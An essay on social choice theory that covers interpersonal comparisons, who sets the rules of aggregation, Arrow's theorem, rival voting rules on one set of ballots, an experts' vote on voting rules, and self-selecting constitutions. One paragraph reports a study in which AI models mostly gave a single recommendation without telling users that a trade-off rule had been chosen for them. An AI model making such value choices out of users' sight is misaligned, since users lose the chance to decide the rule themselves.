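# Voting, Bargaining or Extrapolation: Who Chooses How Human Preferences Are Combined

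## The problem of choosing a way to combine preferences

Preference aggregation means turning what several people want into one decision for all of them. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study it as social choice theory, which dates back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Groups need it in elections, wage talks, constitutional conventions and, more recently, the design of AI systems that serve many people. Much of the research compares methods to find the best one. Because different methods can give different results from the same preferences, it also matters who picks the method, and somebody has to pick one before anybody's preferences can count.

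Five people share a house and have money for one improvement this year. Two want a new boiler, two want the garden cleared, and one wants a bicycle shed. They could vote by filling in ballots, which a rule agreed beforehand turns into a result. They could bargain until all five accept a deal. Since anyone can refuse, much depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them is left with if the talks fail. They could draw two of their names from a hat and let those two decide for the house; choosing decision-makers by lottery is called sortition. Or they could try extrapolation, which replaces what people want now with an estimate of what they would want if they knew more and thought longer, for example after reading the heating bills.

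These four methods are only partly alternatives to one another, because they change different parts of the decision. Sortition changes who decides but leaves open how, and the two people drawn by lot may disagree. Extrapolation changes what goes into the decision, but five people who have read the heating bills may still want three different things. Each method also has several versions. If the housemates vote and the option with the most first choices wins, the boiler ties with the garden. In a run-off between those two, the cyclist's vote decides. If second choices also earn points, and everyone but the cyclist ranks the shed second, the shed can win.

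### What a ranking leaves out

The simplest record of what a person wants is a ranking of options from best to worst. Economists call this ordinal preference because it contains only the order. Cardinal preference also records strength, using numbers whose differences show how much more the person prefers one option to another. With ratings of 9, 4 and 2, the step from the top option to the middle one is bigger than the step from the middle one to the bottom.

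*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) includes a case small enough to work by hand. Two people, here called Ruth and Omar, must settle on one of five options, and each has rated every option from 0 to 10.

| Option | Ruth | Omar | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

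Choosing the option with the highest total gives C, while choosing the one that leaves the less satisfied person as well off as possible gives D. Both are standard aggregation rules, which are methods for turning several people's preferences into one collective choice.

Rankings alone cannot settle whether C or D is better for Ruth and Omar, because she prefers D and he prefers C. Their ratings show that moving from D to C lowers Ruth's rating by 3 points and raises Omar's by 5. But concluding that C is better for the pair requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a point means as much on his scale as on hers, and neither person's ratings provide a basis for it. Suppose one of Ruth's points stands for as much as two of Omar's. Doubling her ratings preserves the order of her preferences and the relative size of the gaps between them, but the totals become 11 for C and 12 for D,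 so D wins. The rule that picks the option with the highest minimum rating also depends on how high or low each person's ratings are overall. If all of Ruth's ratings are five points too low, adding five to each leaves every gap unchanged and C still has the highest total, but C now has the highest minimum too.

Adding up people's welfare requires units that are comparable between people, while looking after the worse-off person requires comparable levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out this distinction formally. Theorists have long disagreed about whether either comparison makes sense. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern field and proved its best-known impossibility theorem about rankings, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen argued that a planner who is judging people's welfare, rather than counting their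 votes, may be entitled to use such comparisons. The difficulty depends largely on how welfare is defined, since people's private feelings are harder to compare than the resources they have to live on.

A group can avoid comparing how much each person has at stake by using only rankings and counting heads, as most elections do. But majority rule between two options gives the greatest total satisfaction if everyone has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the greatest total comes from weighting each vote by what that voter stands to gain or lose. People who count heads are therefore either assuming that stakes are roughly even or ignoring the differences, perhaps for good reasons. Philosophers still argue over whether collective choice requires interpersonal comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that formal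 results have refuted the narrow claim that it does, but defends a broader version of that claim.

An adviser can choose the rule for combining preferences simply by giving an answer. Du put 1,200 conflicts like Ruth and Omar's to three AI models. When the request did not say who should decide how to trade off one person against the other, the models immediately gave a single recommendation in 93 to 98% of cases. When the user told them to choose the approach themselves, they always did. In this condition, given the ratings above, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, while Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. These results do not show that each model has a settled philosophy, because repeating a prompt changed the outcome in 8 to 20% of cases. The task was also artificial, with two people and explicit numbers. But a user who received only the recommendation might never have learned that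 there was a rule to choose.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Choosing a rule for combining preferences is only one of the decisions somebody must make. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the job into three decisions and illustrates two of them with self-driving cars.

Standing means whose preferences count. If a car learns how fast to drive from its occupants, only they have standing, although everyone else has to live with the pollution.

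Measurement is how one finds out what those people want. Baum imagines an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. There is some case for treating either result as her real view. Such discrepancies are not unusual. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ran from −6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future does not matter at all). Much of that spread appears to come from differences in how the researchers measured.

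Aggregation combines many views into one. In the 2000 and 2016 US presidential elections, the candidate with the most individual votes lost because the electoral college groups votes by state. A national count of the same ballots would have produced a different president, though the campaigns would no doubt have run differently under that rule.

Baum argues that these three decisions cannot be left to the collective process itself. People can use such a process to decide who should belong to it, but it will already have members, ballots and a counting rule, which came from whoever set it up. Baum's example is that women in the United States and elsewhere gained the vote when men voted for it.

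The history of women's suffrage in Switzerland shows how much can depend on who gets to decide. In 1929, 170,400 women and 78,800 men signed a petition for women's suffrage, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland*. Parliament backed the petition, but the Federal Council, the national executive, chose not to pursue it. The question reached a federal vote in 1959. Only men could vote, and 67% of those who did opposed it. On 7 February 1971, another all-male electorate approved women's suffrage, with 65.7% in favour according to the Austrian National Library.

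The same history also shows a limit to Baum's argument. The first choice of members was not permanent, since the men eventually enlarged the electorate. But nobody could delegate that first choice, or the power that came with it to decide whether and when to make a second.

Some designers of AI systems favour collective methods because they do not want to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Baum concludes that they will still do so on these three points, though a collective method may reduce how much they impose. Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) argue more strongly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that handing moral questions to a collective procedure relocates the moral decision, often to a place where it is harder to see. "Reduces" seems more accurate than "relocates", because a designer who decides who votes and what is on the ballot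 still leaves more for others to decide than one who fixes the result. How much more depends on the case.

### The regress of procedures

Suppose now that the five housemates cannot agree on a method. They could vote on it, but they would first have to choose a voting rule. If they disagree about that too, they will need another vote to choose the rule. This is a regress of procedures, because choosing a procedure collectively requires another procedure, which somebody must also choose.

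*How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (Dietrich 2005) gives reasons to doubt that going up a level, to choose the procedure itself, helps even once. A group might agree completely on how to elect a procedure and then narrowly elect one from many that its members find almost equally objectionable. Members are also less likely to agree on a procedure than on an option, because there are usually more procedures than options, and procedures are harder to understand. For two people choosing between two options, with ties allowed, there are 81 possible rules for turning votes into a result. For three people there are 6,561. Most of these rules are silly, but deciding which ones to exclude is already part of choosing a procedure.

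The question of standing also leads to a regress, which political theorists call the boundary problem. A democratic vote on who belongs to the people can't be held until it is settled who may vote. One way out is to find a principle that settles membership without a vote. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three candidates, which give a say to those a decision affects, those subject to it, or those who share national, social or cultural ties. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, objects that principles such as the first two only postpone the difficulty, because some official will have to rule on who is affected, and that ruling is political too.

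Attempts to automate the choice have a similar problem. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) split the voters at random into two halves and select whichever rule gives the most similar results for both. The test is sensible, but a person must first list the rules to test and decide to look for consistency. Economists have also identified rules that win when a group uses them to vote on rules. This formally stops the regress, but it doesn't show that the group should have started with those rules.

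In practice the regress stops when a founder writes the first rules or when people keep using the ones they have. Sometimes an outsider intervenes. Women in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden gained the cantonal vote only at the end of 1990, when the Federal Court ordered it. The fact that the regress stops at such a point does not settle whether stopping there can be defended.

### Neutral, or justifiable to the losers

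People who are stuck at this point often ask for a "neutral" procedure, using one word for two different demands. The first is that the procedure should treat all the options alike, which is what "neutral" means in social choice theory. Under such a rule, swapping two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result. The second is that people who expect to lose by the procedure should still have good reason to accept it.

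A rule can be neutral between options without being justifiable to the people it affects, and it can be justifiable without being neutral. Dictatorship is neutral, because reversing everyone's preferences between two options reverses the dictator's too, and therefore the outcome. But it lacks anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, and is hard to justify to anyone except the dictator. A jury rule that requires a large majority to convict, and otherwise acquits, deliberately favours acquittal, and the presumption of innocence is a reason that even a prosecutor who loses can accept. The US Senate departs from equality between voters. Under the compromise of 1787, every state has two senators whatever its population, to protect small states, which had the most to fear from representation by population.

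Accepting a rule is also different from liking its results. Dietrich gives the example of a voter who thinks the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot, is the right rule, but knows that their own candidate would probably do better if only first choices counted. If nobody could accept a rule that worked against their own candidate, no procedure could be justified to the people it disappoints, and people would argue about rules only on the basis of who wins.

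Ruth and Omar's case shows why neutrality is not enough to settle which rule to use. Both of the rules applied to their ratings are neutral, and both treat the two people alike. But once the ratings are known, choosing a rule amounts to choosing between C and D. Telling Ruth that C has the higher total gives her no reason to accept it, because she disputes that totals should decide. She needs a reason that does not assume Omar is right.

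The same five questions apply to any procedure for combining preferences. Whose preferences count? How does anyone find out what those people want? What rule combines their views into one decision? Who decides these three things? And could they justify their choices to the people who stand to lose by them, without assuming the result?

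## Five voting rules, five winners, and a vote among experts on how to vote

Even when everyone agrees on who may vote and what goes on the ballot, the choice of voting rule can decide an election. Suppose 55 people each rank the same five candidates, A to E, and their ballots fall into six groups.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A D E C B |
| 12 | B E D C A |
| 10 | C B E D A |
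| 9 | D C E B A |
| 4 | E B D C A |
| 2 | E C D B A |

The mathematician Joseph Malkevitch set this election as a class exercise in *Who Should Win This Election* (1999). In *Making Voting Equitable* (2022), he counted the ballots under five common rules and got five different winners. Students using the University of Kentucky worksheet *We Have a Winner!*, which has the same ballots, must find, for each candidate, a reasonable rule under which that candidate wins.

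### One set of ballots, five counts

Plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first choices. A has 18, B 12, C 10, D 9 and E 6, so A wins. The rule rewards a large block of committed supporters and ignores all rankings below first. The other 37 voters all put A last, so A would lose to any of the other four by 37 to 18 in a head-to-head contest. Felsenthal (2010) lists the election of such a candidate, known as a Condorcet loser, among voting paradoxes.

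A top-two runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first choices, here A and B, and counts each remaining ballot for whichever of the two the voter ranked higher. B wins by 37 to 18. A candidate needs enough first choices to reach the runoff, and then needs most voters to prefer them to the other finalist. B reached the runoff with two more first choices than C, although C would have beaten B head to head by 39 to 16.

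Instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting or the alternative vote, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, and repeats. E is eliminated first, and four of E's six ballots go to B and two to C. That leaves A with 18, B with 16, C with 12 and D with 9. D is eliminated next, and all nine ballots go to C, who now has 21. B is then eliminated, and all 16 ballots go to C, who beats A by 37 to 18. The rule favours candidates with enough first choices to survive the early rounds and enough lower rankings to gain votes later. E is eliminated before gaining any transferred votes, although all 55 voters rank E in their top three.

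The Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on down to none for a last. D gets 18×3 + 12×2 + 10×1 + 9×4 + 4×2 + 2×2 = 136 points, E gets 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72. D wins because it has the highest average position, even though only nine people rank it first.

Condorcet's method elects the candidate, if there is one, who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. This candidate is called the Condorcet winner, and here it is E, who beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. (Malkevitch's text has 37 to 18 for the contest with D, evidently a misprint.) A candidate can win by slim majorities and with few first choices. The head-to-head results rank the five candidates E, D, C, B, A, the reverse of their order by first choices.

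Approval voting needs information that these rankings do not contain. Voters tick every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. If all 55 people ticked only their favourite, A would win. If everyone ticked two names, D would win with 27 to B's 26, and if everyone ticked three, E would win with all 55. So the result depends on how many candidates each voter finds acceptable, as well as on the rankings.

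Malkevitch makes the point in *Voting and Elections*, a column for the American Mathematical Society. People tend to describe the winner of an election as following from what the voters want, but here the voters' preferences stay the same and only the counting method changes. The five rules are still not equally defensible. The case for A looks weak once the voters' lower rankings are considered. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) reports that many social choice theorists consider it a flaw in instant runoff when a Condorcet winner loses, as happens here. If they are right, E should have won. But a supporter of D can reply that E beats D by only one vote, while D ranks higher on the average ballot. Someone has to decide whether majorities or average positions matter more.

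### When majorities go round in a circle

The case for E also relies on there being somebody who beats everybody else. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that announced his theorem, gave an example in which nobody does. A community of three people must choose between three policies, such as disarmament, cold war and hot war. Their rankings are:

1. disarmament, cold war, hot war
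2. cold war, hot war, disarmament
3. hot war, disarmament, cold war

Persons 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, so disarmament wins that vote by two to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war, and persons 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described the problem in 1785.

A committee caught in such a cycle can still reach a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third, but the option that enters last always wins. If the committee first votes between disarmament and cold war, disarmament wins and then loses to hot war. Disarmament is the final choice if the committee starts with cold war against hot war, because cold war wins that vote and then loses to disarmament. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result,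 even without voting.

### What Arrow proved

Arrow asked whether some other method could avoid this trouble. His theorem covers any procedure that takes a ranking of the options from each person and returns a collective comparison of them, with ties allowed in both. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no such procedure satisfies all five of the conditions below, which follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

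1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking. It compares every pair of options, and if it places *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it places *x* at least as high as *z*.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking has *x* strictly above *y*.
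4. Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person compares *x* and *y* the same way in two combinations of rankings, the group ranking also compares *x* and *y* the same way in both.

*Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (Feys and Hansen, 2019) gives a blunter version for rankings without ties. With three or more candidates, any rule that turns every combination of rankings into a group ranking and satisfies both Pareto and independence always copies the same voter's ballot.

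Independence requires that the group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The Borda count violates it. On Malkevitch's ballots, nine voters rank D first, C second and E third. Suppose three of them move C below E. Nobody has changed their mind about D and E, but each of the three now gives E three points instead of two. E rises from 134 to 137, D stays on 136, and the Borda count elects E. Plurality and both kinds of runoff violate independence too. Head-to-head majorities satisfy it, but they can produce a cycle and so fail social ordering.

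### Choosing what to give up

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and the reasons people offer for dropping one or another bear him out.

Most voting rules in use violate independence. The best argument for requiring it is that violations can reward strategic voting. In the Malkevitch election, two of the four voters who rank E, B, D, C, A could insincerely move D to the bottom of their ballots. D would fall to 132 points and their favourite, E, would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such opportunities systematically to violations of independence. Gerry Mackie objects that the word "irrelevant" in the condition's name is misleading. In the US presidential election of 2000, the condition requires the comparison of Gore with Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. The economist Pearce (2021) goes further in *Individual and Social Welfare*.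 He rejects independence as a requirement on ethical methods of combining preferences, and blames it on an unreflective use of logical positivism, a philosophy that distrusted anything unobservable. The two sides disagree about what a ballot is evidence of. A voter who ranks two other candidates between D and E may have a strong preference between them, which a group might well want to count, or the gap may only reflect who happened to stand.

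Giving up social ordering means accepting cycles, which give power to whoever sets the agenda. Arrow first defended the condition as part of rational choice. James Buchanan objected that a group is not a person and need not be as consistent as one. Arrow then argued instead that the outcome should not depend on the path the group takes to it. Theorists have tried a weaker version, in which strict group preferences must be consistent but ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's other conditions, this version allows only oligarchies, in which a set of people get their way whenever they all agree and each of them can block a preference they oppose.

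Unrestricted domain looks easier to give up. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majorities do not cycle if the number of voters is odd, everyone sees the options as lying along one line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite. The median voter's favourite then wins. The problem disappears when people's preferences have this shape, but a designer who assumes that they do may write a rule that fails for voters who see the question differently. A designer could also exclude preferences about matters that are none of the voter's business. Arrow's 1950 paper compares a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land with his distaste for other people's religion in a distant country. Most people would count only the dislike of smoke. Arrow did not dispute that, but insisted that deciding which preferences are relevant "is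 itself a value judgment".

Few people want to drop weak Pareto, and Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could justify doing so. But Amartya Sen showed that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person the final say over some private matters. Hardly anyone has argued against nondictatorship, though the name "dictator" can be a little unfair. On a committee of three that decides by majority, a member who always copies a neighbour is always on the winning side, and so meets the definition of a dictator without having any power. With an unrestricted domain the name is fair, because the dictator prevails even when everybody else disagrees.

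Another way out keeps all five conditions but rejects the assumption that ballots should contain only rankings. If voters give grades or scores, a rule can take into account how strongly they feel, but that reopens the dispute over whether Ruth's points are worth as much as Omar's.

### How often the rules disagree

Textbook examples may exaggerate how much voting rules disagree. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with only two candidates, majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and never penalises a candidate for gaining support. With three or more candidates, rules can pick different winners, but they often agree. In 1995 the economists Levin and Nalebuff recounted 30 British trade union elections under more than a dozen rules. All the rules picked the same winner except plurality and the single transferable vote (which for one seat is instant runoff).

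In theory, plurality does better than its reputation suggests. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) calculates that with three candidates and many voters, plurality elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, about 88% of the time (119/135). The calculation treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings of the candidates as equally likely, so it does not describe any actual electorate.

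Voting rules have disagreed in real elections. In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count would each have chosen a different mayor. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) analyses a California contest in which majority preferences formed a cycle, so each of three candidates had a reasonable claim to have won. Instant runoff and a top-two runoff rarely choose different winners in real elections, but they did in Oakland because of a few ballots with write-in names.

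In a typical election, choosing the Borda count over a Condorcet method will probably not change the winner. Plurality is the most worrying exception because it is so widely used. But recounts only show how different rules treat the same ballots. A real change of rule would also affect who stands, how they campaign and whether voters report their true first choice, so two rules could lead to different politics even if they agreed on every set of ballots in an archive.

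### The experts vote

In the summer of 2010, specialists in voting procedures met for a workshop at the Château du Baffy in Normandy, and in the closing session they decided to vote on which rule was best (Laslier 2011, *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*). Since different rules may suit different purposes, they narrowed the question to which rule your town should use to elect its mayor. Participants wrote 18 nominations on a paper board. They used approval voting, so each person could tick as many rules as they liked. Twenty-two people voted and one abstained.

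| Rule | How it picks a winner | Approvals (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most ticks | 15 |
| Alternative vote | Instant runoff | 10 |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head victories | 9 |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking that agrees most with voters' pairwise preferences | 8 |
| Two-round majority | Top-two runoff | 6 |
| Coombs | Like instant runoff, but removes whoever has most last places | 6 |
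| Simpson | Smallest worst head-to-head defeat | 5 |
| Majority judgement | Highest median grade | 5 |
| Borda | Most points for position | 4 |
| Black | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda | 3 |
| Range voting | Highest average score | 2 |
| Nanson | Repeated elimination by Borda score | 2 |
| Leximin | Best worst grade | 1 |
| Top cycle; uncovered set | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise often several winners | 1 each |
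| Plurality | Most first choices | 0 |
| Fishburn; untrapped set | Further Condorcet methods | 0 each |

Approval voting won, with 68% of voters approving it. No other rule had the approval of more than half. On average, voters approved between three and four rules. The result somewhat surprised Laslier, because the workshop had hardly discussed approval voting.

The experts used approval voting to choose among the rules, and approval voting won. William Zwicker, who had proposed using it, thought the group would split over the idea and meant it as "a conversational grenade" to restart a stuck discussion. Nobody objected or suggested an alternative. Laslier defends the choice on practical grounds. Ranking 18 rules was hardly feasible in the time, and approval voting copes well with a list containing many near-duplicates. Half the rules on the list were Condorcet methods, and their supporters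 could approve several without splitting their vote.

Still, another rule might have produced a different winner, and the ballots are not detailed enough to rule that out. In Laslier's figures, eight people ticked approval voting but not the alternative vote, and three did the reverse. Seven ticked both and four ticked neither, so we can't tell from their ballots which of the two these eleven preferred. If at least nine of them preferred the alternative vote, it would have won a head-to-head contest. That would be a lopsided split, and approval voting was more likely ahead. But two of the eleven, Dan Felsenthal and Vincent Merlin, ranked the alternative vote higher in statements they wrote afterwards. Laslier recounted the approval ballots in several ways, and approval voting stayed first each time. Copeland overtakes the alternative vote for second place when each voter has a single vote,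 divided equally among the rules they ticked. However, all of these recounts rely on ticks, which are not enough to recover full rankings.

Several participants made this point. Nicolaus Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to learn the general level of support for each rule before further discussion, but he wanted more time and rankings to decide which was best. William Gehrlein wrote that approval voting is the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". Moshé Machover held that a higher principle, which he took to be majority rule, must govern the choice of a rule, so he approved only Condorcet methods. This avoids an endless series of votes on how to vote, but only for people who already share his principle.

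If 49% of people strongly prefer one option and 51% slightly prefer another, Laslier thinks the 49% should prevail, and he ranks range voting first of the 18 rules. Felsenthal ranks it last because it relies on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which he considers impossible. Arrow and Sen disagreed about the same thing. Laslier and Felsenthal both know the theorems, so more mathematics seems unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

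The vote is stronger evidence against plurality than for approval voting. Nobody ticked plurality, and since people who tick anything normally tick their favourite, it would presumably have received no votes under its own rule either. Still, Zwicker admits that he ticked many rules partly to make plurality look bad. Nicholas Miller observed that plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections, which effectively have two candidates. Felsenthal's full ranking puts plurality fourteenth, two places above approval voting.

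The vote does not show which rule is best, even though the 22 voters were specialists. Baum objects to wisdom-of-crowds arguments in general, because the claim that a crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd itself. The specialists had several such standards, including majority rule, total satisfaction and ease of explanation, and the vote could not settle which to use. They also answered different questions, since some had in mind a large electorate and others a town council choosing its own mayor. The list of rules was informal. Fuad Aleskerov knew of more than 30 that could have been on it, and nobody proposed Laslier's own favourite Condorcet method.

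### What ordinary voters ask for

One of the 22, Antoinette Baujard, had asked members of the public to try out other rules. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) draws on experiments around the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, which used the two-round system. In her statement to Laslier, Baujard says that most voters in such experiments are frustrated by rules that barely let them express shades of opinion. She adds that many spontaneously preferred range voting, and some begged to give negative grades.

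Only two of the experts approved range voting. Baujard would favour it in an ideal world, but she voted only for approval voting, because people use grades differently and those who know how to exaggerate gain influence over those who don't. Her reasons are good, but they led someone who had listened to what voters wanted, and agreed with much of it, to vote for something else on their behalf.

Her observation includes no numbers and doesn't explain why people liked the grades. They may have wanted to express themselves more fully, or thought that a low grade for a rival would help their own candidate. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter could ask some people to choose a rule before they learn how support is divided, and others after. If the second group leaned towards whichever rule suited their candidate, the difference between the groups would roughly measure self-interest.

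Like the first group, the experts could not work out which rule would help their side, because their question named no candidates for mayor. Some did have another kind of stake, including two who campaigned for the alternative vote in Britain. People who vote on a real reform usually know much more, and the 18 supporters of A in Malkevitch's election would have an obvious reason to defend plurality. One of Laslier's referees suggested that the 2010 ballot might be the last "naive" vote on voting rules, because everyone in the field now knows the result.

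## Letting a rule choose itself: constitutions and the regress of procedures

The experts in Normandy got past the question of how to vote on voting rules because nobody objected to approval voting. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) had already proposed unanimous agreement as the general solution. They asked when a person would let the group decide something instead of leaving it to individuals. That depends on how the group decides, since someone might trust a two-thirds majority with a matter they would never leave to a bare majority. So the group needs a decision rule first, and their next question, "How is the rule itself chosen?", leads to the regress of procedures.

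Their solution was to require everyone's consent at what they called the constitutional stage, when people choose the rules for later decisions. They chose unanimity because any other rule lets some people impose burdens on others who have not agreed to them. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they imagine many owners drilling into one pool of oil, each leaving less for the rest. An owner with modern equipment may welcome a joint limit on drilling but be outvoted when a majority sets the quotas, so only a veto guarantees that the group will not leave him worse off.

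Buchanan and Tullock did not want to require unanimity for everyday decisions, because getting everybody to agree takes time and effort. They expected people to agree unanimously to let smaller majorities decide many things. Each person would weigh what they might lose when outvoted against the bargaining they would be spared. They thought such an agreement was plausible because people at the constitutional stage cannot tell which side they will be on in later decisions. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others has reason to judge a rule by how it works over many votes.

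### Does unanimity protect whatever exists?

If everybody must consent to a change of rules, anyone who does well under the present rules can block it. Robert Tollison recalls in his foreword to *The Calculus of Consent* that some early reviewers thought the book favoured the status quo for this reason. He calls that shortsighted because the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting. It did, but its influence on later research doesn't answer the objection. The economist Murray Rothbard was harsher, criticising the unanimity rule for putting "a stamp of approval on existing government actions" in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*. When A and B outvote C, a defender of the system can say that C consented to the rules, even if nobody ever asked C.

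Buchanan and Tullock replied that a change worth making can always win unanimous support, given time to find the right compromise, because those who gain from it can compensate those who lose. In their example, a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. The neighbours could pay a tax to fit the factory with a device that stops the smoke, and everyone would then agree to the change. They held that if no such deal were possible even when bargaining took no time or effort, the harm was only apparent. Compensation need not involve money, since people who care about different issues can each give way on the one that matters less to them.

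The reply shows that rules can still change under unanimity, but the status quo determines who has to pay. The neighbours must buy clean air from the factory because the factory is already smoking. If they had started with a right to clean air, the factory would have had to buy their permission. Poor neighbours may also be unable to pay for clean air, however badly they need it. In the Swiss vote of 1971, over a third of the men who voted opposed women's suffrage. Under a unanimity rule, those men could have kept women from voting until somebody offered them enough to agree. Even a unanimous result would have been an agreement only among people who already had the vote.

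Buchanan and Tullock admitted that people can use their theory to decide what they ought to do only if they accept individual consent as its basis. So the regress stops at a value judgement that is attractive but was not itself adopted by unanimous vote.

### When voters know what each rule will do

People are less likely to agree on a voting rule when they know how each one will affect them. Suppose the 55 voters in Malkevitch's election choose a rule before they choose a candidate. They know one another's ballots, and each ranks the five rules by the winners they would produce. Plurality would elect A, the top-two runoff B, instant runoff C, the Borda count D and head-to-head majority E. If changing the rule required unanimity, the voters would be stuck with whichever rule they started with, because there is no pair of candidates that all 55 rank in the same order, so somebody would veto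 every replacement.

Voting on the rules does not help either, because every rule passes the test of choosing itself. The voters rank the rules exactly as they rank the candidates, so a plurality vote on the rules elects plurality, a Borda count elects the Borda count, and the other three rules also elect themselves. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives a smaller example, with 19 voters and four rules. A further vote on how to choose the rule for choosing the rule would only reproduce the five-way split.

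Now take both kinds of runoff off the menu. Three rules remain, and the voters fall into three groups.

| Voters | Ranking of the rules, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 28 | Head-to-head majority, Borda, plurality |
| 18 | Plurality, Borda, head-to-head majority |
| 9 | Borda, head-to-head majority, plurality |

In a plurality vote on which rule to use, head-to-head majority gets 28 votes, plurality 18 and Borda 9. In a Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, head-to-head majority gets 65 points, Borda 64 and plurality 36. Head-to-head majority also chooses itself, beating Borda by 28 to 27 and plurality by 37 to 18. All three rules therefore select head-to-head majority, which chooses E.

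No voter has changed their mind, but removing two of the five rules from the list produced agreement where there had been none. Even the rules that would have elected somebody else now recommend the rule that elects E, which makes the argument for E look stronger than it is.

A person who knew the ballots and drew up the menu of rules could do more than that. With only two rules to choose from, all five counting methods pick the one that most voters prefer. Offering the top-two runoff against plurality would elect B. Offering instant runoff against either of those would elect C, the Borda count against any of those three would elect D, and head-to-head majority against any other rule would elect E. No pair of rules would elect A. In Arrow's example, control over the order of the votes depended on a cycle of majorities, but here the menu affects the outcome without one.

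### Going up another level

The regress can sometimes end by itself. Suppose the available rules are plurality, the top-two runoff and the Borda count, which elect A, B and D respectively. When voters rank these rules, 26 put the runoff first, 18 plurality and 11 Borda. Plurality and the runoff both choose the runoff, which would elect B. The Borda count chooses itself, by 66 points to the runoff's 63, and would elect D.

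The voters still disagree about which of the three should choose the rule, so they vote on that. Two of the three routes lead to B and one, the Borda route, leads to D. The 29 voters who prefer D to B put the Borda route first, so plurality and the runoff must both select it. Voters are indifferent between the two routes to B, and if they split fairly evenly over which to rank higher, the Borda count selects the Borda route as well. All three rules then lead to D, so a further vote would be pointless.

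Once the available rules lead to only two outcomes, a majority normally prefers one of them, and a vote at the next level can settle on it. If every rule leads to a different outcome, as on the menu of five, further levels may repeat the split forever. With three candidates, a very large electorate with random preferences, and a menu of plurality, Borda and anti-plurality (which elects the candidate with the fewest last places), the levels can converge more than 98% of the time. This is encouraging if the group has agreed on those three rules. The figure also depends on two assumptions: that people care only about who finally wins, and that those who are indifferent between two rules rank them in a way that allows agreement.

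The menu of rules still influences the outcome even when there is convergence. With the same 55 ballots, the process converged on D when the menu included the runoff and on E when it included head-to-head majority.

### Koray's theorem

A rule that chose itself whatever the ballots and the menu would at least avoid this problem. In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proved that almost no such rule exists. His theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, are neutral between options, and are unanimous, meaning that if everyone ranks the same option first, that option wins. Such a rule is universally self-selective if it chooses itself for every combination of rankings, over any finite set of options, and against any finite list of rival rules. With three or more options, the only rules covered by the theorem that are universally self-selective are dictatorships.

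Voters are indifferent between two rules that would pick the same winner, and a rule passes the test if any way of breaking those ties lets it choose itself. A dictatorship passes because no other rule would pick a winner the dictator likes better. The Borda count fails, as Koray and Slinko show with an example of three voters. Two of them rank the options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count picks b, with 9 points to a's 8, while a dictatorship of the first voter picks a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so if the three use the Borda count to decide between the two rules, they get the dictatorship.

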